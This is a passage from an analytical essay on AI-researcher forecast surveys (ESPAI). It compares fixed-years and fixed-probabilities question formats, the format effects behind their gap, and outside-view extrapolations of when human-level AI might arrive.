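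The same logic applies to the medians of the two groups. Suppose the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group is that the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. Half of that group then puts the 50% point at 40 years or sooner, so they must give at least a 50% chance of arrival within 40 years, and the other half must give at most 50%. If the fixed-years group holds the same beliefs, its median answer to "how likely within 40 years?" must be 50%. The same holds for 10% and 90%. Because this comparison requires no fitting or averaging of curves, any mismatch between the medians must come from chance or from the way people answered.

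### How far apart the answers are

In 2016 the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent asked about 40 years gave 30%. The next table makes the same comparison, using the 2016 medians published by AI Impacts, for every case where the fixed-probabilities group's median answer was a year that the fixed-years group was asked about, so no interpolation is needed.

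| Milestone | Within | Fixed probabilities imply | Fixed-years median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last to go | 50 years | 10% | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 years | 10% | 3% |
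| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years group gave the lower probability in eight of the nine rows and the same probability in the other. This is weaker evidence than eight independent results, because the same respondents, only about 97 across both formats, answered all the questions about occupations. A single row, such as the one for surgeons, could easily be off by ten points. The HLMI row is based on 259 respondents.

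The difference between the two formats in the 2023 survey is unlikely to be due to chance. In the raw answers for HLMI listed by AI Impacts, the fixed-probabilities group gave median times of 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years group gave median probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. The figures of 17 and 34 years come from each group's aggregate curve, but the raw medians show a similar gap, reaching 50% at 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and at 40 years in the fixed-years format.

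Retail sales, a job that most respondents expect to be automated fairly soon, shows how little the two sets of answers overlap. In 2023, half of the fixed-years group put the probability of full automation within 20 years at 50% or less. In the fixed-probabilities group, a person who expected the probability to reach 50% in 20 years was at the 85th percentile, later than most. The answers were even further apart at 50 years, where the fixed-years median was 90% but more than 85% of the other group expected to reach 90% sooner.

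The effect doesn't seem to depend on expertise. Before the 2016 survey, the organisers tried their questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most of the questions produced the same gap. AI Impacts (2017) calls the evidence "modest", which was fair when the evidence came from one survey and its pilots. Grace (2022) reports that the effect also appeared in the 2022 answers about HLMI, and the much larger 2023 survey found it again.

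The two formats agree much better on how opinion has changed than on when HLMI will arrive. Between 2016 and 2023, the fixed-probabilities median for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20, and the median for a 90% chance fell from 100 years to 50. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years in 2016 and within 20 years in 2023. The time by which that group gave a 10% chance fell from 20 years to 10. So by almost every measure, the time to HLMI halved in both formats.

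### Testing the possible causes

ESPAI has no experiment that isolates the cause of the gap, but the published numbers are detailed enough to rule out some explanations, at least as complete ones.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little away from it. The fixed-years form shows respondents 10, 20 and 50 years, which they may take as the normal range for AI milestones. If so, they should give later dates for near milestones and earlier dates for distant ones than they otherwise would. The 2016 answers about retail sales fit this pattern, since the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance within 13.5 years and the fixed-years group expected it later. The answers about full automation of labor do not, because the fixed-probabilities median was 90 years and a form that stops at 50 should have led to earlier dates. Instead, the fixed-years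 group gave a 3% chance at 50 years, while the other group's answers imply 10%.

A different kind of anchoring fits better. Someone who has to supply a number of years may start at the present, count forward and stop once the date no longer seems absurdly soon, which makes the forecast too early. Someone who has to supply a probability may start at 0%, work upwards and also stop too soon, which makes the forecast too late. Both errors would occur whether the milestone is near or far. This is speculation, but the organisers could test it by asking some of the fixed-years group for the probability that HLMI will *not* exist in 20 years. If people stop too soon on the way up from zero, they will understate that probability as well, which will make their forecasts earlier than those of the rest of the group.

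**Reluctance to state high probabilities.** People often avoid the ends of a scale. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that people's reported beliefs leaned towards the mean of the distribution. A fixed-years respondent who feels nearly certain that lorries will drive themselves in 20 years might therefore write 75%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 90% is already on the form and she only has to fill in a date. This would explain why the gap in the table is so wide wherever the fixed-probabilities answers imply 90%. AI Impacts also notes that the fixed-years curves are slightly flatter.

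This explanation can't account for the rows with small probabilities. A pull towards the middle should raise small probabilities, but the fixed-years group gave 5% for surgeons within 10 years and 3% for full automation within 50 years, while the other group's answers imply 10% for both. If people avoid only high numbers, small ones should be unaffected.

Asking how many years will pass before HLMI has a 90% probability suggests that such a time will come. A respondent who thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI never exists has no correct number to enter. She may instead answer as if the question asked when HLMI will arrive, assuming it does.

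This explanation makes a numerical prediction. Let *c* be her probability that the milestone ever arrives. If the fixed-probabilities answers assume arrival and the fixed-years answers do not, then at any date

fixed-years probability = *c* × fixed-probabilities probability

For HLMI in 2016, 30% = *c* × 50%, so *c* would be 60%, which is a reasonable belief. For retail salespeople, 60% = *c* × 90%, so *c* would be about 67%. But the same fixed-years group gave a median of 91.5% to the automation of retail sales within 50 years, and *c*, the chance that it ever happens, must be at least that high. Treating group medians as one person's answers is crude, but the discrepancy is large. Presupposition may contribute to the HLMI gap, but it can account for only a small part of the gap for retail sales.

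A sceptic in the fixed-years group can enter 0% for all three years. The fixed-probabilities form has blank boxes for numbers and, unlike Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, no "never" option. Respondents could still type "never", and in 2023 Grace and colleagues counted such answers as 100,000,000 years.

From this coding, we can estimate how many people answered "never". The average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four answers of 100,000,000 would produce among 875 respondents. For a 50% chance, apparently nobody answered "never", because the average was 1,310 years and a single "never" would have raised it above 100,000.

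The missing option could have influenced the forecast in two other ways. Sceptics may have typed a large number instead, but the median would be the same whether they answered 500 years or "never". Or they may have left the question blank, so that only optimists remained. In the retail figures, about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at 20 years or sooner, against about half in the other format. For missing sceptics to explain that gap, they would have to make up about 41% of the original group. But at least 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, and data cleaning removed about 8% of all answers to the milestone questions, so missing sceptics cannot be the main cause.

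**Misreading the three boxes.** In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell with time. They discarded another 117 because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities on another question. These people seem to have divided 100% among three separate periods instead of giving the chance that the milestone comes by each date. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance that a milestone comes in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the thirty years after that. She should write 20%, 50% and 100%, but if she treats the boxes as separate periods, she writes 20%, 30% and 50%. Those numbers rise, so her answer is kept unless she gives falling numbers on another question, and it makes her forecast look much later than it is.

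The survey provides more direct evidence for this explanation than for the others, because some people who make the error give answers that reveal it. How many others made it undetected is unknown. But the error should not affect the first box, since "within the next 10 years" means the same thing on either reading, and the two groups still differed there. In 2023 the median in that box was 10% for HLMI, while the fixed-probabilities group reached 10% after only 5 years.

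The labels on the fixed-probabilities form could also affect answers about tasks and occupations. Some people may respond to "a small chance" and ignore the 10% in brackets. To them, a small chance might mean 2%, so they would give an earlier year. But the HLMI question has no such labels and still shows a large gap.

### Experiments on the same choice

Decision analysts, who help organisations put numbers on uncertain quantities such as costs or oil reserves, also have to choose between these formats. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared them in an experiment using a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose share of the disc is the chance of winning a spin. One method fixed the probability on the wheel and used participants' comparisons to find the matching value of the uncertain quantity, which corresponds to ESPAI's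 fixed-probabilities question. The other fixed the value and used the comparisons to find its probability, which corresponds to ESPAI's fixed-years question.

Fixed values did slightly but consistently better than fixed probabilities. They led to fewer answers in which the cumulative probability fell, and to more accurate and precise estimates of the percentiles. The method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

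In 1999, the psychologists Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found a larger difference when they compared questions about one side of a distribution, such as the probability that a country's population exceeds a stated figure, with questions that asked people to produce a whole interval. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) summarises this and related work. People were only marginally overconfident when they judged statements on a scale from 0% to 100%, but extremely overconfident when they produced intervals for the same kind of quantity. Often only about 40% of the true values fell inside intervals that people had called 100% certain. The researchers call this format dependence, because conclusions about how well people know the limits of their knowledge depend on the question format.

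The two formats in the 1999 comparison also differed in that one concerned a single tail and the other concerned both. Hansson and colleagues removed this difference. Twenty students produced 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of countries drawn at random from a United Nations list of 188. Twenty others saw the same intervals and stated the probability that each contained the true figure. The second group overstated its accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, and the first group by significantly more. The students who had judged intervals then produced some of their own for the same countries and became about as overconfident as the first group, so one person can show both patterns within an hour or so. *Subjective Probability Intervals*, a 2004 paper with two further experiments, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated intervals instead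 of producing them.

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference without assuming any bias in people's reasoning. A student asked about Burma's population recalls perhaps four other Asian countries and treats them as typical. If one of the four has between 25 and 60 million people, she gives that range a 25% probability. This estimate is rough, but over many questions such estimates are nearly right on average. If she has to produce a range herself, she uses the spread of her four examples, which nearly always understates the spread of the whole population of countries. Her range is probably also centred in the wrong place. By their calculation, a 50% interval built from four remembered cases contains the truth only 34% of the time, and a "100%" interval built from three contains it about half the time.

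The 2016 answers suggest that AI researchers may also use a shortcut to build their ranges. For three of the seven milestones in the occupation and HLMI questions, the lowest fixed-probabilities median is half the middle one and the highest is double it: 5, 10 and 20 years for truck drivers, 25, 50 and 100 for AI researchers, and 50, 100 and 200 for an occupation among the last to be automated. Each median was calculated separately, so the pattern doesn't prove that individuals halved and doubled. But someone who picks a middle number of years and then halves and doubles it is not thinking very hard about what would make the milestone unusually early or late.

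### From country populations to AI dates

If the laboratory result carried over directly, the dates people give for 10% and 90% would be too close together, around a middle date that was about right. The fixed-years curve would then be higher than the fixed-probabilities curve at early dates and lower at late ones, and the two would cross near 50%. The 2016 answers about truck drivers fit this pattern, since both groups gave 50% at 10 years and the fixed-years group was lower at 20. The answers about surgeons don't fit at the early end, where the fixed-years group gave 5% at 10 years and the pattern predicts more than 10%. The 2023 answers about HLMI fail to fit in the same way. Narrow ranges can explain part of the gap at high probabilities, but something else must shift the whole curve.

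There are other reasons for caution. Burma's population is a definite number, and a student who knows the populations of neighbouring countries can draw on them. A researcher predicting when AI will master a narrow task may also have a few examples, such as how long programs took to master chess or Go, but nobody has examples of machines that can do every task. The account based on small samples should therefore apply better to laundry folding than to HLMI, although HLMI has one of the best-documented gaps. Dates are also awkward to estimate, because a predicted milestone cannot lie in the past but may be centuries away or never come. Abbas and colleagues also had their participants compare bets, which is slower than typing three numbers into boxes in a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

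Experiments on format mostly measure whether ranges are too narrow or answers inconsistent. The main puzzle in ESPAI is that respondents asked in one format gave earlier dates across the board, a bias AI Impacts had not seen outside its own surveys. Grace and colleagues cite earlier work documenting differences between the two formats, but found no clear guidance on which gives more accurate predictions. The experiments give a modest reason to trust the fixed-years format for the width of a forecast, but hardly any reason to prefer its median.

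Waiting for events will not settle this quickly either. If AI milestones arrive sooner than most researchers forecast, the format that produces earlier dates will score better, even if it is worse at getting people to report what they believe. A fair test would compare the two formats on many milestones, some that arrive early and some that arrive late.

### What each format is good for

Fixed-probabilities questions are better suited to comparisons over time. A respondent who said 40 years in 2016 meant 2056, and one who said 20 years in 2023 meant 2043, so their answers can be converted to dates by addition. Fixed-years questions ask about a new date in every survey. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first ESPAI and by 2043 in the third, and AI Impacts points out that the answers become comparable only after a full curve is fitted to each. When Grace and colleagues tested whether opinion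 had changed between 2022 and 2023, they used only the fixed-probabilities answers. The time to a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by about 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4), of which a little over one year is the time between the surveys. Müller and Bostrom also used fixed probabilities, so only the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI's answers can fairly be compared with theirs.

Fixed-probability questions also adjust to the distance of the milestone, because everyone supplies a median, whether it is 5 years away or 500. Fixed-years questions reveal little about milestones that are much nearer or further away than the organisers expected. In 2016 the fixed-years medians for full automation of labor were 0%, 0.01% and 3%, which give almost no information about when the group expected it to become likely. In 2023 more than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave 100% to the automation of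 retail sales within 50 years, which doesn't show whether they expected it in 5 years or in 45.

Fixed-years answers are easier to score. Once the year has passed, everyone has given a probability for the same event, and each answer can be scored with the Brier formula. Fixed-probabilities answers give each person a different set of deadlines. One researcher's 50% date may arrive in three years and another's in thirty, so an organiser who scored only the dates that had passed would be judging the people who expected the milestone soonest.

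Fixed years are also better for measuring small chances of early arrival, which matter to anyone planning for a surprise. A government may want to know whether researchers put the chance of HLMI within 10 years at 1% or 8%. The fixed-probabilities form has no question about probabilities below 10%, so the answer depends entirely on the curve an analyst draws between today and the respondent's first date. With fixed years, respondents can give that probability directly, though people have trouble with probabilities near zero. Respondents who think the milestone may never arrive also have a natural way to answer.

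A repeated survey could combine some of these advantages by asking about the same calendar years, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050, in each round. The answers could be compared and scored without curve fitting. The organisers would have to add later years as the early ones passed.

### Averaging the two

Grace and colleagues treated the two formats equally in 2016 because they could not tell which was better, and the later surveys did the same. The researchers fit a curve to each respondent's answers, in either format, and average all the curves. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 24 years, in 2047. At that point the fixed-probabilities curve is above 50% and the fixed-years curve is below it by about as much. The headline date would have been different if the software had assigned twice as many people to one format as to the other.

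An organiser who has to publish one number and doesn't know what causes the gap is right to choose something in between, such as the average, because this limits the possible error. If researchers would settle on 17 years after careful reflection, the average of 24 years is 7 years out, while the fixed-years figure is 17 years out. If they would settle on 34 years, the average is 10 years out, while the fixed-probabilities figure is 17 years out.

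But averaging the two formats removes the bias only if they err in opposite directions by similar amounts. Anchoring on zero might produce errors like that. If instead some people misread the fixed-years boxes, all of the error is in that format, and the average keeps half of it. The remedy then is to rewrite the question. A larger sample would make the average more precise but no closer to what respondents would say on reflection.

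Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, defends combining answers across question formats. He accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on how one asks, but he thinks a survey has to combine such answers to be useful. He also notes that the earlier analyses reported HLMI and full automation of labor separately while merging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers to each. This is a fair criticism, because the difference between formats matters to readers as much as the difference between HLMI and full automation of labor. The paper on the 2023 survey gives both HLMI figures, 17 and 34 years, in its text, but its abstract gives only the combined date of 2047. The abstract could also state that the date was 2040 or 2057, depending on the format.

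## Outside-view questions: extrapolating from progress so far

An outside-view question asks respondents how far their own research area has come since they joined it, and an analyst then works out a date from the answers. ESPAI has asked such a question since 2016 as a check on its direct HLMI and FAOL questions, which in both formats ask respondents to put a number on something that has never happened. The dates worked out from the outside-view answers range from about two decades to almost four centuries away, depending mainly on who answers and on whether the analyst assumes progress will speed up.

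### Inside and outside views

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish singular information about the case at hand, such as the plot of a new novel, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. They argue that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty. Someone planning a building sees no particular reason to expect a delay, because a strike, a late delivery and a spell of bad weather are each unlikely. But if ten independent obstacles each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 65%. Kahneman and Tversky use the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

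In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blame overly optimistic forecasts on the "inside view", in which people treat their problem as unique and neglect past statistics. The outside view starts from those statistics.

Kahneman's favourite example comes from his own work on a school textbook. In McKinsey Quarterly's *How to take the 'outside view'*, he recalls asking each member of the team to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. According to Collins's *The outside view*, about 40% of those teams had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. The expert already knew about the other teams when he wrote down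 his own estimate, which was roughly the same as everyone else's.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students predicted they would submit in 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The average delay excludes four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, and would have been longer with them. But students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). A survey of AI milestones could similarly put them in roughly the right order while getting all the dates wrong in the same direction.

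AI researchers' dates are not necessarily too early. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish a task, and these observers predicted dates that were too late. A researcher who forecasts HLMI is predicting both her own work and that of thousands of strangers, so the planning fallacy could be weak or even reversed.

Kahneman and Tversky also propose a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The forecaster picks a reference class (a set of similar past cases), finds its average outcome, makes an intuitive guess about the present case, and estimates how well such guesses usually predict outcomes. She then moves her guess towards the average:

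corrected forecast = class average + *r* × (guess − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. Planners have since adopted its central idea, calling it reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association was recommending it for non-routine projects by 2005.

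The procedure needs past cases, and Kahneman and Tversky say that some forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have hardly any. HLMI is at least as unusual as that cure, so an outside view of it has to use some other kind of history.

### Hanson's question and ESPAI's version

Robin Hanson extrapolated from the history of AI research itself. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and compared the field with what he had known about twenty years earlier. He guessed that his area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in that time, without noticeable acceleration. A few other attendees with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. Hanson wrote that if their answer was typical, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps "a great many centuries".

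He kept collecting answers until 2017 and added the condition that people should judge their field as it was conceived twenty years earlier. Researchers often name a new area after something that has started to work, so respondents who judged only the areas with current names would leave out old goals that nobody had reached and overestimate progress.

ESPAI's version asks respondents which AI research area they have worked in for longest, and for how many years. AI Impacts gives the wording of the main question, which describes three levels of progress:

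- A is where the area was when the respondent started working in it.
- B is where it is now.
- C is where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

Respondents say what percentage of the distance from A to C the area has covered so far. They then say whether progress was faster in the first half of their time in the area, faster in the second half, or about the same in both.

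This version is more precise than Hanson's, but it covers each respondent's own career, which may be short, instead of a fixed twenty years. It also lacks his condition about old definitions, so a respondent can name "deep learning" as her area, which became prominent because it succeeded.

### From a fraction to a date

Let *T* be the number of years a respondent has worked in the area and *f* the fraction of the distance covered in that time. If progress has a constant speed, that speed is *f*/*T* per year and the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years. The respondent has already seen *T* of those years, so

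remaining time = *T*/*f* − *T*

If 10% of the distance was covered in Hanson's twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/0.1 = 200 years at that rate, of which 180 remain. At 5%, it takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. A person might give these two round numbers almost interchangeably, but the estimates differ by 200 years.

Now let the speed double every decade. Call the distance covered in the first decade one unit, so that the second decade covers two. If those three units are 10% of the distance, the whole distance is 30 units and 27 remain. The next three decades would cover 4, 8 and 16 units, which is 28 in total. The area therefore reaches human level in slightly less than 30 years instead of 180. With smooth doubling, the formula is

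remaining time = 10 × log₂(1 + 3/*f*) − 20

| Share covered in the past 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Years left if speed doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 |

The estimates in the middle column depend almost entirely on the fraction, which is hard to judge when it is small. The fraction matters much less in the last column, where the doubling time is important. If the speed doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, an area that had covered 10% would need about 49 more years.

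ESPAI's answers don't give a doubling time because respondents say only in which half progress was faster. A respondent who thinks the second half was slightly faster gives the same answer as one who thinks it was five times as fast. The organisers could fix this by asking what share of the progress happened in the second half.

### What the answers gave

AI Impacts ran the constant-speed calculation on Hanson's poll and on the 2016 ESPAI. To make them comparable, it counted the remaining years from 2020 and took the median in each group.

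| Group | Answers | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| ESPAI 2016, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The extrapolated figure for all ESPAI respondents happens to equal the direct fixed-probabilities median for HLMI, which was 40 years from 2016. This match doesn't mean the two methods confirm each other, because the extrapolated date depends on how many newcomers happened to be publishing at the two conferences. It lies between the dates for newcomers (2044) and veterans (2162).

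Hanson suggested that his poll gave later dates because he asked only people with twenty years of experience, and the 2016 figures partly support him. AI Impacts gives two possible explanations for an effect of experience: most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers saw only the fast part, or newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress.

The first reason, acceleration, would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap, so some of it probably comes from chance, differences between areas, or newcomers' enthusiasm. Two colleagues in the same area face the same remaining distance, so if both judge it correctly, their projections differ only because they average the speed of progress over different periods. If one has worked there for five years and the other for twenty, the veteran's average speed is at least a quarter of the newcomer's, even if the area made no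 progress in the first fifteen years. Her projection can therefore be at most four times as long. Counted from 2016, when people answered, the medians were 28 years for newcomers and 146 for veterans, a ratio of about five. The exact limit depends on how long each group had really been working, and there were only eight veterans.

Another comparison produced a contradiction like the one between HLMI and FAOL. Some respondents named all of machine learning as their area, while others named a part of it, such as robotics. Human-level performance across the whole field should come no earlier than in a typical part, but the median projection was 32 years for the whole field and 44 for the parts. AI Impacts lists 69 people in the first group and 70 in the second. The total of 139 exceeds the 107 answers in the analysis, so at least one group size must be wrong.

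For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The early preprint gave only the answers about acceleration, and the projection appeared in the journal version in 2025.

The formula printed in the journal is "time / fraction of progress * 100", where the 100 converts a percentage into a fraction. This gives the total time from A to C, including the years already worked. A person who has spent five years in an area and thinks it has covered 25% of the distance gets 5/25 × 100 = 20 years, of which 15 remain. The analysis of the 2016 answers subtracted the years already worked, but the description of the 2023 analysis mentions no subtraction. The text nevertheless counts the 19 years from 2023.

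Either the printed formula omits a step or the published figure is too high. If the figure is too high, the corrected one would be about 14 years, because the median respondent had been in their area for five years. This is only an estimate, since the median of a difference need not equal the difference of two medians. The error would affect the interpretation, because the projection would be ten years shorter than the direct HLMI forecast rather than five years shorter. Anyone could settle the question using the anonymised answers linked from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

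The two surveys also allow a rough test of the constant-speed assumption. In 2016, the median projection was 40 years from the time of the survey. If areas had kept moving at the speed respondents described, it should have dropped to about 33 years by 2023, but the published figure was 19. The test is only rough because different people answered and they named different areas. Still, the large drop fits what respondents reported about acceleration. In 2016, 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 10% thought it had been faster in the first half. In 2023, the figures were 60% and 17%.

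### Can anyone measure the distance?

AI research has no agreed unit of progress, so "a quarter of the way" doesn't have the clear meaning it has on a road, and the choice of unit changes the estimated date. Suppose a speech recogniser's error rate fell from 40% to 20% in one decade and to 10% in the next, while people make 5% errors. Measured in percentage points, it has covered 30 of the 35 points needed to match people, so the formula gives about three more years. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it has covered two of three, so the formula gives ten. Most areas of AI have no single measure like speech recognition's error rate, and ESPAI doesn't ask respondents which measure they had in mind.

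The lack of a unit matters most when the resources behind the research are growing exponentially. Suppose an area covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, while computing became a thousand times cheaper. At constant speed, the other 95% would take nineteen more such periods, and if the price of computing kept falling at the same rate, it would drop by a further factor of 10⁵⁷. It is hard to believe that software needs anything like that much computation to match a human brain. It seems more likely that researchers' sense of the distance covered grows slowly at first and quickly near the end. Someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck can resist this argument, because cheap computing would not replace insights that arrive at a steady pace.

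"Human level" is also vague. It has a fairly clear meaning for speech recognition, where one can compare a program's transcript with a typist's. But respondents in 2016 named areas such as optimisation and Bayesian learning, which are mathematical methods with no obvious human performance to compare them with. Asking only about areas defined by a task would make the fractions easier to interpret, but it would exclude many of the people who work on the methods behind recent progress.

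Even if we knew exactly when every area would reach human level, we would not know when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median area reaches human level, but says that this is "not a perfect proxy". A few very successful methods might automate every task while most other methods are still far from human level. Or HLMI might need every area defined by tasks, in which case it would have to wait for the slowest one. Four of the 2016 projections were over a thousand years. Some necessary areas may not exist yet. Grace and colleagues accept that no particular share of areas corresponds to HLMI, but argue that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own field to reach human level far earlier or far later than machines mastered all tasks.

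That defence makes the question a rough consistency check, which seems about right. It also means the 19 years and the 24 years measure different things. The direct forecast comes with a probability, while the projection is only the date by which half of the respondents' areas would reach the milestone if progress continued at the same pace.

The objection with the largest numerical effect is that progress is accelerating, and ESPAI's organisers concede it. They say their projections should tend to be overestimates because most respondents had seen progress speed up. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argues against extrapolating the speed-up. He points to earlier AI booms, each with demonstrations that impressed people at the time, and doubts that the current one is different. He also argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements, so one impressive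 result such as AlphaGo is weak evidence of the overall pace. If the boom is temporary, the veterans' long average is the better guide because it includes slow years as well as fast ones.

A deeper objection is that the fraction is itself an inside-view guess. A respondent knows how many years she has worked in the area, but to estimate what fraction of the progress has been made, she has to imagine all the remaining work, including problems nobody has encountered yet. Forecasters who ask how long similar projects took don't have to do this, which is the main advantage of using a reference class.

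Hanson replies that some guesses are better than others. He thinks that a question about AI in general makes people think abstractly and neglect messy details, whereas a person who has spent twenty years on one difficult problem is keenly aware of everything that still doesn't work. He also notes that people answer the abstract question inconsistently when its wording changes. This is a reasonable argument for asking about specific areas, but a weaker one for the arithmetic that follows, because someone can be aware of obstacles without knowing how quickly researchers will overcome them. Hanson also makes the method conditional on research staying "in a similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

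### Hanson's examples since 2012

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers by person and area, so we can see what each one implied for 2026. The last column of the table assumes the same constant speed as the 372-year projection.

| Area | Respondent and year | Covered in 20 years | Implied total by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 8.5% |
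| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 33% |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | under 1.6% |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 15% |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 7.5% |

The language forecasts have failed badly. Programs now translate, summarise and answer difficult questions in ordinary prose, and it would be strange to say that they have covered only a third of the distance to human ability, let alone 15%. The two forecasts also disagreed from the start. Kautz's figure, given three years after Cardie's, was half of hers, which implies a wait of 180 years instead of 80. They were experts on much the same subject, but the formula turned the difference between their inside-view guesses into a 100-year gap between the forecasts.

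The poll's headline result rests on Mitchell's answer. An answer of 5% gives 380 years, and counting from 2020 instead of 2012 removes eight, which leaves exactly 372. Mitchell had studied analogies with letter-string puzzles, such as what *ijk* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their analogy problems, including puzzles of this type. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then found that GPT models scored much lower when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, while people still did well. That was good evidence that those models did not reason as flexibly as people. But one would not expect a field that has covered only 8.5% of the distance to be debating whether a program can still solve these puzzles with a shuffled alphabet.

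Mitchell's estimate of 5% for the years from 1992 to 2012 may still have been fair, with a much faster period to follow. If the field covered 5% in those twenty years and the other 95% in, say, the next fifteen, its average speed rose by a factor of about 25. Or the early work may have been worth far more than 5%, because it prepared methods that proved useful later. Nobody can tell these possibilities apart without a unit of progress, and a forecast that assumes constant speed fails in either case.

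The poll's 2012 respondents reported no noticeable acceleration. Four later respondents did see some, and three of them placed it within the previous five years or less. Neural networks began to outperform older methods in vision and speech at about that time, so the tools changed, and so did the regime that Hanson's condition refers to.

The robotics answers are harder to score. No respondent specified a test for their percentage, and a robot that picks parcels from a bin may or may not count as progress in "grasping" as researchers understood it in 1994. Timothy Meese's answer of 5% for "early human vision processing" may not concern AI at all, since he studies vision in people and could have been describing how well scientists understand it.

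### Other methods with the same name

ESPAI's organisers call their fractional-progress question an "outside view" approximation, and Hanson uses the term for his calculation too. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that the phrase now covers far too much. The 1993 definition he quotes describes looking at the statistics of similar cases (a reference class). By 2021 he had heard people use the phrase for extrapolating trends, deferring to expert surveys, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounded like science fiction. He had also heard one well-known model of AI timelines called both an inside view and an outside view. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he worries that people trust the other methods because of the good reputation that reference classes earned.

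A reviewer of the post replied that a term can be useful even if people misuse it, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another commenter thought the methods have something in common, since people use outside views to look for patterns and inside views to look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo found the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Either way, the fractional-progress question needs its own evidence. It extrapolates a trend from an expert's guess, so experiments with thesis students or statistics on building projects do not show that it works.

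Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which Kokotajlo mentions with approval, are closer to the original idea. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced human-level AI. He uses four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to develop, to decide how likely success was in the first year. Every year without success then lowers the probability for the next. In a simplified version, let *p* be the first-year probability, *n* the number of years that have failed and *k* the number of years ahead. The chance of success within those *k* years is

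*k* / (1/*p* + *n* + *k* − 1)

If research began in 1956, 70 years had passed without success by 2026. With a *p* of 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2050 is 24/393, or about 6%. With a *p* of 1 in 100 it is 12%, and with a *p* of 1 in 1,000 it is 2%.

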